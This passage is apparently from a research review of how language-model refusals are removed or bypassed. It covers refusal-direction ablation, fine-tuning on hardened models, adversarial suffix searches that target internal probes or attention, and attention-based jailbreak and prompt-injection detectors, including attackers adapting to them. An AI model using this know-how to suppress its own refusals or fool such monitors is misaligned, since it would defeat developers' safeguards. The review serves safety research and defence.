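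The size of that advantage is much less certain than its direction. In their main experiment, Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version gave a harmful answer. An attacker can also try many versions, but counting this way raises the success rate. When they chose a single version of the SEAM model in advance, using other requests, its success rate on this benchmark was 58% instead of 73%. The results for TAR also vary widely. Ablation succeeded on 26% of requests from this benchmark in the main experiment and on 83% in the comparison above. On HarmBench, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search.

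A second group found that fine-tuning still works on hardened models if the attacker tries enough variations. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with published defences built in. They used eight kinds of fine-tuning and one attack on the model's internal representations, but did not test the removal of a refusal direction. They tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, and accepted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a knowledge test. They rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly it complied, and were able to push every model above 0.74.

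Fine-tuning succeeded against all five defended models, including one that had been through training that simulates ablation. Kuo and colleagues also found that their training against ablation did not change the success rate of fine-tuning. Someone with the weights can try both ablation and fine-tuning, so a defence against only one of them gives little protection.

The defences did better against weaker attackers. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to a short run on mostly harmless data, one tuned defence cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. That might help against accidental damage or a careless attempt. TAR, which had the clearest effect on fine-tuning in both studies, also reduces a model's general ability so much that few developers would release the result. A model protected with Kuo and colleagues' version of TAR scored 47% on a general knowledge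 test, compared with 68% for the unprotected model, and Hossain and colleagues measured an even steeper loss on a harder test.

Ordinary releases have not become reliably more resistant to removal of the refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer models from the same developers. After the direction was removed, the share of refusals the newer models kept ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than the older models' share.

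For now, ablation saves attackers effort on hardened models, but other methods also work. The claim about the risk profile would be false for a model that truly resisted fine-tuning and kept its abilities but was still vulnerable to ablation. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection requires removing the harmful knowledge itself, because a model that only refuses to share it will remain exposed to such attacks.

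### How common the modified models are

All of this concerns what one capable person can do. A method that adds nothing to that person's abilities can still matter if it lets many more people do the same things.

Uncensored models were already spreading before mid-2024. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new ones per month began to climb in April 2023, from 42 that month to 872 in March 2025. Their total of 11,598 overstates how often people deliberately removed safety training, because about three quarters were compressed copies of other uncensored models and the list includes popular base models that were never trained to refuse. Among the rest, they counted 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning and 548 made by ablation, so fine-tuning was still much more common nearly a year after the refusal-direction finding.

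Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 ablated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Citing a US research consortium on counterterrorism, NPR adds that ablated models now outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways.

Software seems to have contributed more to the change than the original paper did. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) tracks 3,471 uncensored models, excluding repackaged copies, from January 2024 to early March 2026. Producers released about 89 a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the removal of refusal directions appeared. Over the next four and a half months, they released about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

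The tool cannot account for the whole increase. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other methods, well above the earlier 89. Interest in uncensored models was probably growing anyway. But the jump came about seventeen months after the paper appeared in mid-2024, and this pattern fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that releasing easy software reaches people who could not have applied a paper's results themselves.

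Arditi and colleagues' assessment was therefore more accurate about what an expert could do than about how many people would remove refusals. The paper is not responsible for all of this, since somebody had to write the tool, and the same person might have automated fine-tuning instead. But an edit that needs no harmful answers and no training run is easier to automate, and this convenience, though minor for an expert, made the method suitable for everyone else.

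The number of modified models doesn't show how many people use them, because one person can strip a model of its safeguards and upload it, and thousands can download it without knowing how it was done. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories whose names or descriptions suggested safety removal, with 43.1 million downloads in total. For comparison, one popular unmodified model, a mid-sized Qwen, had 38.4 million. Downloads also count the same person more than once, and the search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't always imply that anyone removed safeguards. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the models and found that they complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models, so the label is usually accurate.

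### Whether people misuse them

Criminals were using uncensored models before the refusal direction was known. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found some that ran on Pygmalion-13B and on an uncensored version of Llama 2, both of which anyone could download from Hugging Face in January 2024.

Lin and colleagues later found 52 websites and 229 open-source applications that used uncensored models, along with 32 listings on three underground forums. The forum listings mostly concerned erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. 10a Labs identified 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The 25% figure is a rough guess, because a single language model classified the applications and nobody checked its results against human ratings.

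The timing in the 10a Labs data counts against a simple link between ablation and misuse. New applications began to appear faster in mid-2025, months before the automated tool came out, and 10a Labs attributes the rise to software that made the models easier to install. Developers seem to have had enough uncensored models already but to have been waiting for a convenient way to run them.

Accounts of harm from ablated models are anecdotal. NPR mentions a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither case shows that the model gave useful help, and only the second appears to involve ablation. Ablated models also have legitimate users, including security researchers who need a model that will discuss attacks. Because people run these models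 on their own computers, the developers have no record of what they ask.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to gather. Hugging Face records when each model appeared, and 10a Labs could identify the general method behind roughly four in five of the originals it found. For every open model with safety training since 2023, a researcher could work out how long the first fine-tuned version without refusals and the first ablated version each took to appear. In the one case Volkov gives, a good uncensored version of the largest Llama 3, made by ablation, was public 20 days after Meta released the model. If fine-tuned versions of most models followed within days, ablation only changed which method people used, but the finding increased the supply of uncensored models if many have an ablated version and never got a fine-tuned one.

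Published comparisons of the two methods measure computing costs and success rates but give little evidence of how many people could carry them out. Finding out how much skill each method requires would take an experiment with people. Researchers could train a model to refuse something innocuous, such as questions about gardening, and ask volunteers with different levels of experience to remove the refusals by one method or the other. They would have to record the total time and money spent, including on data preparation, and check the quality of the resulting answers.

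Misuse is the hardest part to measure. The best evidence would probably come from criminal investigations that recover the model from a suspect's computer and establish how its safeguards were removed. Investigators would also need to check whether a fine-tuned model of similar ability was available at the time, because the suspect could have done the same thing with that model, without using the refusal direction.

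## Whether targeting internal signals beats targeting the output

Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them to remove its refusals, so searching for an adversarial input makes sense mainly when someone else controls the copy being attacked. Suppose a company runs an unmodified Llama model behind its own chat service. An attacker can't edit that copy, but can download the same weights, search for text that works on them and send it to the service. A published refusal direction might help with that search, whereas fine-tuning and ablation would change only the attacker's own copy.

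GCG and similar methods search for adversarial inputs by targeting the model's output. Four studies have compared this with targeting an internal signal, and their results depend heavily on which output-based attack they used as a baseline. Targeting internal signals worked far better than GCG on small models. Against stronger baselines, it worked about as well and saved some time.

### Large gains on small models

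The best results for internal signals come from Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*. They adapted GCG's search procedure to three internal objectives and tried each on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters:

- The probe objective lowers the harmfulness score that linear probes give to the request at several layers.
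- The direction objective moves the activation towards the harmless side of the refusal direction, also at several layers.
- The attention objective shrinks the output of four attention heads that seem to take part in refusal.

The baseline was an improved version of GCG. A reply counted as a success only if it contained no explicit refusal and another language model judged it harmful. The researchers read ambiguous replies themselves.

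| Model | No attack | GCG | Probe | Direction | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 12% | 85% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 6% | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0% | 53% | 84% | 54% | 34% |

The probe objective worked on at least 80% of requests for every model, while GCG almost never worked on the two Llama models. The probe search was also much faster, taking between about six seconds and four minutes per jailbreak, whereas one GCG attempt took between 35 and 117 minutes, depending on the model. Training the probes took roughly 15 more minutes, once for each model.

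Part of the saving comes from running less of the model. A search that targets the output has to run the whole model for every candidate, while one that targets a probe can stop at the probe's layer. Some of these searches ran only a third of the model.

The comparisons are uneven, though. GCG's 53% success rate on Gemma is over ten attempts. Its single-attempt rate was 20%, so the probe's lead there may be larger than it looks. The attention figures also allow several attempts. On the larger Llama model, Winninger and colleagues ran GCG only 24 times, and a method with a 10% success rate would still have about an 8% chance of failing every time. Qwen was too easy to attack to show which objective works better. Attacking randomly chosen heads worked about as well as attacking the ones that seemed to matter for refusal.

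On Llama 3.2 1B, the probe objective succeeded 88% of the time and the direction objective 53%. This gap is puzzling because the probes' weights pointed in roughly the same direction as the refusal direction. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor formula for the direction objective. If so, the choice of formula can change the success rate by 35 percentage points, and some of the probe objective's lead over GCG might also come from a well-chosen formula rather than from targeting internal signals.

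### Fewer refusals, few harmful answers

Cakar and colleagues got a much weaker result on an older and larger model, Llama 2 7B. They too kept GCG's search procedure and changed the objective. Their task was harder because they wanted one string that would work on every request, including those not used in the search, and they stopped after 200 steps. All five of their internal objectives reduce the projection on the refusal direction but differ in where they measure it.

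| Objective | No refusal phrase found | LlamaGuard: harmful | HarmBench: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening (GCG) | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One layer, one token, towards zero | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| One layer, one token, below zero | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| One layer, all tokens | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| All layers, one token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| All layers, all tokens | 91% | 9% | 1% |

With the broadest objective, HarmBench classified only 1% of replies as harmful, compared with 62% when Cakar and colleagues ablated the direction. The objective looks like a clear improvement on GCG when measured by phrase matching, since it removed refusal phrases from 91% of replies, close to the 98% from ablation.

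Cakar and colleagues suggest, based on the phrase counts, that the model spreads refusal over many layers and tokens. The harm classifiers' results don't clearly support this. HarmBench flagged the most replies as harmful with one of the narrowest objectives, and LlamaGuard with the broadest. All of these rates are below 10%, so the order could easily be due to chance.

Suppressing a sign of refusal does not necessarily produce a harmful answer, because the search gets the same reward whether the reply is useful, vague or nonsensical. GCG's objective at least rewards the beginning of an answer.

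Replies that neither refuse nor comply can be common. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports on 10,000 replies from a Llama model with a defence that makes it assess the request before answering. About 32% were explicit refusals and 5% were successful attacks. In the other 64%, the model assessed the request but neither refused nor did the harmful task. Counting every reply without an explicit refusal as a success would have raised the success rate from 5% to 68%.

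Using a language model as the judge doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a judge that was supposed to detect jailbreaks but instead detected the absence of a refusal. The judge reported jailbreaks in 61% to 70% of replies to harmless requests.

Ablation and the search both suppress the same direction, so it is less obvious why only ablation produced harmful answers. Text may not be able to suppress the direction as thoroughly as ablation can. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) offers some support for this. It reports searches for text that would push four models away from refusal, using 22 harmful requests. Without the added text, HarmBench's classifier judged between one and three of each model's 22 replies harmful. The text raised that number, but the effect was much weaker than when the same method targeted a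 direction associated with German.

Winninger and colleagues found contrary evidence. On the smallest Llama model, which has 1 billion parameters, successful strings kept the projection on the harmless side throughout the later layers. When the researchers edited the activations directly at the same four layers, the projection drifted back towards refusal between edits. So text can sometimes suppress the signal quite thoroughly, at least in a model this small.

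The search may also lower the signal by changing what the request means to the model. When Winninger and colleagues added a long string, or put it before the request, the model often answered a different question. Llama responded to nearly all their requests about bombs with recipes for cakes with an "explosion" of flavours. The activations had presumably moved to the harmless side because the model was now answering a harmless request. In other attempts, the model wrote a Python class called "Bomb". The researchers attribute the Python answers to their data, since 46% of the requests in the collection they drew on concern cybersecurity.

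Harmfulness and refusal may also be separate signals. *HARC* (2026) reports that their directions diverge in some layers, most strongly in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that some successful jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the model still represents the request as harmful. An unsuccessful jailbreak might also suppress refusal, if the model no longer refuses outright but still avoids the harmful part of the request. That would fit Cakar and colleagues' results, but nobody has checked it on the model replies from their study.

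Even within a single search, the objective only roughly predicts which strings will succeed. In one of Winninger and colleagues' runs, 92 of 160 candidate strings produced a jailbreak. The string with the lowest objective failed, and the string that produced the best-rated reply had an objective about 45% higher. Cakar and colleagues evaluated only the string with the lowest objective in each search, so they may have discarded better ones.

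The attack's success also depends on where in the model the search measures the signal. When Winninger and colleagues targeted a single middle layer, the activation crossed to the harmless side there, but later layers moved it back and the model refused every time. With three targets spread through the model, the attack always worked. This agrees with Cakar and colleagues' view that a wider target is better. Winninger and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the reply was harmful.

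Cakar and colleagues also report that larger models resist both kinds of attack. Their evidence on size comes from Google's Gemma 3 family, where the success rate, measured by phrase matching, fell from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 34% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. But those experiments used a different method, with an output-based objective. Cakar and colleagues tested internal objectives only on Llama 2, so the Gemma results don't show how well those objectives work on larger models.

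### What a refusal probe saves

*Refusal Before Decoding* tests this on a larger model and against a stronger baseline, AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from a hand-written jailbreak and repeatedly rewords it, keeping the versions that make a compliant opening most likely. Collu, Conte and colleagues replaced that likelihood with the score of a refusal probe they had trained. In each round, the full model answers the most promising versions, and the search stops when a judge finds a harmful reply.

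They tried this on 100 requests per model, with probes at several layers. They also ran a control that kept the versions for which the probe predicted refusal most strongly, which is the opposite of what an attacker would want.

| Model | Starting text alone | Output (AutoDAN) | Probe | Probe, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 100% | 92–100% | 90–99% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 4% | 87% | 82–96% | 89–92% |
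| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0% | 89% | 28–82% | not tested |

These success rates are more trustworthy than most because a person who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with 98 of the 100 sampled.

On the two small models, the reversed probe worked about as well as the normal one, so the probe can't have been guiding the search. Rewording the text many times and testing some of the versions was enough, largely regardless of how the program ranked them. The results on these models are therefore not evidence that the probe is a good objective, and they provide little evidence about the output-based objective either.

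The results on the 27-billion-parameter model are more informative because the choice of signal made a large difference. Attacks targeting first-layer probes succeeded on 28% to 32% of requests, while those targeting the best probes in later layers reached 82%. AutoDAN, which targets the output, reached 89%. A gap of seven requests in 100 could be chance, so targeting a well-placed probe probably worked about as well as targeting the output.

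*Refusal Before Decoding* concludes that probes become more useful as models grow. They do seem to become more useful for guiding the search, since on small models the search needed no guide. But on the largest model, the output guided the search at least as well as the probes did.

The probe's main benefit is a modest gain in speed. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe in the tenth layer cut the time to generate and score each round's candidates by about 72%, from 17.4 to 4.8 seconds, but the average time for a whole attack fell by only 13%, from 868 to 754 seconds.

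Most of an attack's time goes to generating replies with the full model and judging them, which the probe doesn't speed up. AutoDAN needed about 20 rounds on average, so scoring candidates took roughly 340 of its 868 seconds. With the probe, scoring took only about 110 seconds, but the attack needed nearly four more rounds, and each extra round meant more replies to generate and judge. Attack times also varied so much that the difference in total time isn't statistically significant.

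The same applies to the small models, where early-layer probes roughly halved the scoring time. Whole attacks on Llama took 43 seconds on average with AutoDAN and between 45 and 69 seconds with a probe, but on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fastest probe cut the average from 139 to 85 seconds.

### Changing one part at a time

All three studies replace the output-based objective with an internal one. An attacker could combine the two objectives by searching for text that both lowers the refusal signal and makes a compliant opening likely. In principle, this would avoid the problem in Cakar and colleagues' results, because a vague or nonsensical reply would no longer satisfy the objective.

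Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, tested such combinations by changing one part of a strong output-based search at a time and running each version on Gemma 3 12B. Each version produced 45 strings, from 15 harmful requests and three random starting points. They appended each string to 100 other harmful requests and had a classifier score the replies. A meaningless string scored 2%.

Two of the eight changes added an internal signal to the objective. One penalised activations that pointed along the refusal direction, and the other rewarded attention to the appended string, which tends to occur when a jailbreak works. Neither gave a consistent gain. The median score was slightly higher than the original with the refusal term and slightly lower with the attention term.

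Several changes to other parts of the attack helped considerably more, raising the median by a factor ranging from 1.5 to more than 2. Two of them used interpretability to prepare the attack, through a copy of the model with its refusal direction ablated, but the search itself still targeted the output.

This is the cleanest comparison available, but its scope is narrow. Ben-Tov and Sharif never used an internal signal on its own, so they didn't test Winninger and colleagues' method. They used only one model. They also took each term's weighting from earlier papers, and a different weighting might have done better. When they searched for strings that worked on ten requests at once, the attention term did help, raising the median to about 1.5 times the original. That figure comes from only seven strings, but it is a reason not to treat "no gain" as a general rule.

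The refusal term may have added so little because an output-based search already suppresses the refusal direction as a side effect. Arditi and colleagues took one appended string that made Qwen 1.8B comply and measured the refusal direction on 128 harmful requests. With the string attached, the activations looked much like those of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left the direction strongly active. One string on one small model is weak evidence, but it would be easy to repeat the measurement on the strings that Ben-Tov and Sharif have released.

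### Beating GCG is not enough

Most of the apparent advantage of internal signals comes from comparisons with GCG, which often does badly on recent models. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) reports a 5% success rate for GCG on Llama 3.1 8B after 100 steps. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) reports 33% on Llama 2 7B and only 2% on Llama 3 8B. In the same tests, another attack with an output-based objective reached 58% on Llama 2 and 91% on Llama 3. A new method can therefore beat GCG by a wide margin on Llama 3 and still be worse than an existing attack that targets the output.

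Results on Llama 3.2 3B show how much the choice of baseline matters. In Winninger and colleagues' tests, GCG never succeeded against this model, while the attack targeting the probe succeeded 80% of the time. But when Collu and colleagues ran AutoDAN on the same model, it succeeded on all 100 requests. The two studies used different requests and judges, and AutoDAN started from text that already worked a third of the time, but its results show that output-based search can succeed against this model.

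A search can also be fast without targeting internal signals. Cakar and colleagues' other method, which they ran on Gemma 3, uses no internal signal and took 2.5 minutes where GCG took 81 minutes on the same hardware. It also succeeded more often, as measured by phrase matching. The probe searches that took seconds may still be faster, but nobody has compared them with a fast output-based search on the same model.

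Ben-Tov and Sharif also compared 14 search algorithms, using the same output-based objective and compute limit for each. GCG did fairly well, but one of its variants did significantly better. When a study pairs a new objective with a new or carefully tuned search algorithm, researchers can easily credit the objective with gains that came from the algorithm.

Targeting an internal signal therefore works, and on small models it can be very fast, but there is little evidence that it gets attackers results they couldn't get by targeting the output. Faster searches matter to someone who needs a new string for every request, and to developers who run the same searches to test their own models. They matter much less to someone who needs one jailbreak and can wait the 15 minutes or so that AutoDAN took on the 27-billion-parameter model.

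### A test that could decide it

A better experiment would use one strong search algorithm to target the output alone, the internal signal alone, and both together. *Refusal Before Decoding* comes closest, but it doesn't test both together, and it includes only one model that was hard enough to attack for the objectives to perform differently.

Every search should have the same total compute budget, which should cover training probes and generating and judging replies. Researchers could then plot success rate against budget. If internal signals only save time, the curve for searches that use them will rise sooner but end at the same success rate as the curve for output-based search. If searches that use internal signals find jailbreaks that output-based search misses, their curve will end higher, and publishing such signals would be a more serious matter.

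Controls take little extra work and would prevent a lot of misreading. Running the search with a reversed or random direction shows how much of its success is unrelated to the signal. The reversed probe would be particularly useful on the 27-billion-parameter model. Researchers should also record how far each string lowers the projection and compare this with ablation. If the strings lower it as far as ablation does and the answers are still harmless, incomplete suppression can't be the reason. The more likely explanation is that the added text changes how the model interprets the request.

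Studies also need more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%, a study needs about 350 requests for each objective. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take nearly 1,500. Testing every objective on the same requests would lower these numbers somewhat, but the 100 requests in *Refusal Before Decoding* can reveal only large differences.

The choice of models probably matters most. Only one of the four studies tried an internal signal on a model with more than 12 billion parameters, and the clearest successes come from models with 3 billion or fewer. Future tests should use models that can't easily be jailbroken by simple rewording, because on the small models even a probe pointing the wrong way led to a jailbreak about nine times out of ten.

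## Attention patterns as target and as defence

A low projection on the refusal direction indicates that added text has changed how a model handles a request, but does not reveal the mechanism. Attention is the obvious place to look for it, because only attention moves information between tokens. In 2025, two research teams found that in some jailbreaks, attention shifts away from the harmful request or towards the attacker's text. Both teams used this finding to build a defence, and one also used it to strengthen an attack.

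### How the shift works

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after each user message to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model starts its answer from the last of these template tokens. That token is the same for every message, so any information about the request at that position has arrived through attention. When a request is harmful, some attention heads normally carry information from the harmful words to this token, and later layers use it to produce a refusal.

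Text added by an attacker competes with the harmful request for attention, because each head's weights sum to one. The table below shows invented weights for one head at the last template token. In this example, the harmful request carries a harmfulness signal of 10, all other text carries none, and the model refuses if at least 4 reaches that token.

| Input | Weight on request | Weight on added text | Weight on everything else | Signal passed on |
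|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 0.80 | none | 0.20 | 8.0 |
| Request with random text | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 6.4 |
| Request with optimised text | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.4 |

The head multiplies the signal by the attention weight, so the request alone passes on 0.80 × 10 = 8. Adding random text draws some attention away from the request, but the model still refuses. Optimised text draws away most of the attention, and the signal passed on drops below 4 even though the request's wording is unchanged.

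The real process is more complicated, partly because attention heads don't all behave alike, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024 of them. Added text also adds its own information to the last token, which may push the model towards complying whether or not the request loses attention.

### Two ways to measure it

In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) divided the attention on the harmful request during an attack by the attention on the same request on its own. In the invented example, this ratio is 0.8 with random text and 0.3 with optimised text. They measured almost the same values in Gemma 2 9B, where the median ratio across all heads fell from about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search to about 0.3 at the end. The added text stayed the same length throughout the search, so length can't explain the drop.

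Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models and with two other attacks, AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking. Many-shot jailbreaking puts a series of invented conversations before the request, in which an assistant answers harmful questions. For these attacks, they took finished jailbreaks and replaced part of the text with placeholders. The more of the text they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because almost anything that depends on the jailbreak text would rise or fall with the attack's success.

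Attention weights are also an imperfect measure of influence, since a token can have a large weight and still contribute little. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, therefore measured what each part of the input adds to the last template token. Their dominance score for a part is

dominance = (c · t) / (t · t)

where c is the part's contribution in a given layer, t is the sum of all contributions, and the dot means the dot product. Suppose the added text contributes (3, 3), the request (1, 0) and everything else (0, 1). The total is (4, 4), so the added text scores 24/32, or 0.75, and the other two score 0.125 each. The scores always sum to one.

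Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG to make 1,200 strings for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. They call the share of requests a string works on its universality. Most strings had a universality above 2%, and the best reached between 20% and 60%. In the upper half of the model, the GCG strings had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of added text, including a hand-written jailbreak, while the request's contribution nearly vanished.

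Strings with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 strings, the rank correlation between the two was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation held among attempts that ended in refusal, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of the model having complied. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the strings' ranking, so other factors must explain much of what makes a string universal.

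### The same measure in attack and defence

Ben-Tov and colleagues strengthened the attack by adding a term to GCG's objective that rewards attention from the template tokens to the added text. They also weakened it by finding the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and cutting each to a tenth of its size while the model was answering. This defence doesn't require knowing which part of a message is the attack, so a developer can apply it to every message.

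| Model | Universality, standard GCG | Universality, with attention term | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% | 60.0% | 23.7% |

The attention term made the average string more than four times as universal on Llama, where standard GCG hardly worked, but only 1.1 times as universal on Qwen, where standard GCG already worked well. It required no extra computation. Attackers usually get universal strings by optimising for many requests at once, which takes proportionally more computation. Given as much computation as one such search over ten requests, GCG with the attention term produced at least one better string than that search in eight of nine comparisons, and standard GCG did so in five.

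These gains are measured against GCG, which is often a weak baseline. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's later tests, adding an attention term gave no consistent gain, possibly because an output-based search already produces strings that dominate the template tokens.

Suppression cut attack success by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4 and did little harm to ordinary performance. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday instructions with a reference model's answers, the three models' win rates fell by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most one point. However, the 1,500 test prompts used strings made for undefended models. The results therefore show that suppression weakens existing GCG attacks, which is easier than defending against attacks designed with suppression in mind.

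Hu and colleagues' defence, Attention Sharpening, increases the differences between attention weights. An attention head computes raw scores and then converts them into weights. Raw scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but doubling the scores first changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12.

Sharpening attention doesn't necessarily return it to the harmful request. If the added text already has the larger weight, sharpening gives it even more. Hu and colleagues expect the attack to fail either way, because the model will either detect the harmful request and refuse, or attend too little to the request to give the harmful answer. Either outcome may be good enough for a defence, but since both lower attack success, a drop doesn't confirm their explanation of jailbreaks.

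They tested sharpening on jailbreaks from four methods, all of which had worked on the undefended models. On average, 51% still worked, ranging from 28% on Gemma 2 9B to 75% on Mistral 7B. The average AlpacaEval win rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. An earlier defence, which weakens the tokens that matter most to a jailbreak, did about equally well. Another, which randomly alters the message several times and combines the answers, let only 29% of jailbreaks through but reduced the win rate to 66.1%.

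Hu and colleagues also reran GCG against models with sharpening switched on. The average success rate fell from 42% without the defence to 23% at its strongest setting, which also makes ordinary answers worse. Much of the improvement came from Qwen 2.5 7B, where success fell from 63% to 11%, while on Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 11% to 9%. GCG could adapt to the defended model, but it still optimised for the usual compliant opening. An attacker who also targeted attention might do better.

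### Catching instructions hidden in documents

Most of the 2026 work on attention as a safeguard concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model reads while doing a task for a user. The user's request is harmless, but the model may obey the hidden instructions instead. If it does, its attention should shift from the user's task to that material.

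Attention Tracker (Hung et al., 2025) detects attacks that draw a model's attention away from its task. It selects the attention heads that attend less to the task during sample attacks, averages the share of attention they give to the task, and flags an input when that average is low. Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random attack is rated more suspicious than a random harmless input. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

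Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that Attention Tracker works well on short texts but badly on the long, structured data that agents retrieve with their tools. Averaged over five models, it scored 0.97 on a set of short injections but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, which hides attacks in such data. In one of the models, 42% of heads attended more, rather than less, to the user's task during AgentDojo attacks, and Attention Tracker excludes such heads by design.

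Kawasaki and Lee's own detector uses all the attention heads and learns how much weight to give each. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo after training on AgentDojo examples, but no more than 0.65 after training on other data. These figures are rough because there were only 51 AgentDojo examples. Still, a detector that needs training on similar attacks offers limited protection against new ones.

Attention Tracker did much better in Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which compared five internal signals on two larger models, with 2,000 attacks each. They separated the attacks that the model obeyed from those it ignored:

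| Detector and model | AUROC, obeyed attacks | AUROC, ignored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Attention Tracker, Gemma 4 26B | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| PIShield, Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| PIShield, Gemma 4 26B | 0.82 | 0.98 |

PIShield, a probe trained to detect whether an injection is present, was best at catching attacks that would have failed anyway, perhaps because both the probe and the model can easily recognise a blatant injection. Attention was a better guide to whether the injection had taken control. Gupta and Tembey caution that differences in wording, length or type of attack could also explain this. Their inputs clearly separated the task from the document, which may be why attention worked better here than on AgentDojo.

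Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained one attention probe to detect injections and another to predict whether they would succeed, and the two relied on largely different heads. In Qwen 3 8B, detection needed only about 10 heads, while predicting success typically took 100 to 300. The distinction is useful because a service that rejects every document containing an injection also refuses work it could have done safely. In one set of tests, Attention Tracker rejected all the attacks that the model would have ignored. The two probes together rejected between 0% and 12% of them, depending on how the developer had worded the task, and the successful attacks they let through made up at most 3.8% of all attempts.

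Many harmless documents contain instructions. For example, a grammar tool's output may tell a writing assistant to simplify long sentences. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlignSentinel* that helpful and hostile instructions can produce similar attention patterns because they often use similar words. They trained a classifier to treat the two as separate categories, and report that it detects hostile instructions substantially better than earlier methods.

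### Attackers who know about the defence

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of an attention-based detector against an informed attacker. Its system, Rennervate, uses attention to identify the injected words and deletes them so that the model can continue its task. An attacker with full access to Llama 2 7B searched for injections that would both control the model and fool the detector. These succeeded in 93% to 99.5% of cases without the defence and in 0% to 5% with it. Attackers who could see only the model's replies did somewhat better against the defence on Llama 3 8B, succeeding in up to 19% of cases.

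Deleting text lowers the quality of answers. On Zhong and colleagues' main dataset, a judge preferred answers based on the cleaned text 44% to 47% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. On a grammar-correction task the figure was 2% to 17%, partly because fragments of the injections remained and partly because one wrongly deleted word can spoil a correction.

*AttnTrace* (2025), which uses attention to trace a harmful output back to the passage responsible, also reports that an optimised attack had difficulty reducing attention to the malicious passage enough to hide it. This makes sense because a model can't follow an instruction without drawing information from it, so making the model obey the passage conflicts with keeping attention to it low.

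How much they conflict is less clear. A model might need only a few heads to pick up an instruction, and a detector that averages over many heads could miss them. A failed search also shows only that one method found no successful attack within a limited budget. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks, but their attackers never saw the detectors' scores, and the paper lists attacks designed against the detectors as future work.

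### Does the shift cause the failure?

There is good evidence that GCG jailbreaks work partly through attention from the template tokens to the added text. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked this path in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed, whereas blocking the added text's other paths only occasionally mattered. When the researchers wrote the compliant opening of the model's response themselves, blocking the path still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks for most strings, so the path does more than produce the first agreeable words.

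They also tried the reverse, copying the attention output at the template tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. The model then complied in most of the 300 pairs tested.

These experiments show that the path matters, but they leave open whether the jailbreak works by drawing attention away from the request or by supplying something of its own. Blocking the path removes whatever the added text contributes and also returns attention to the request. Copying the attention output likewise transfers both effects.

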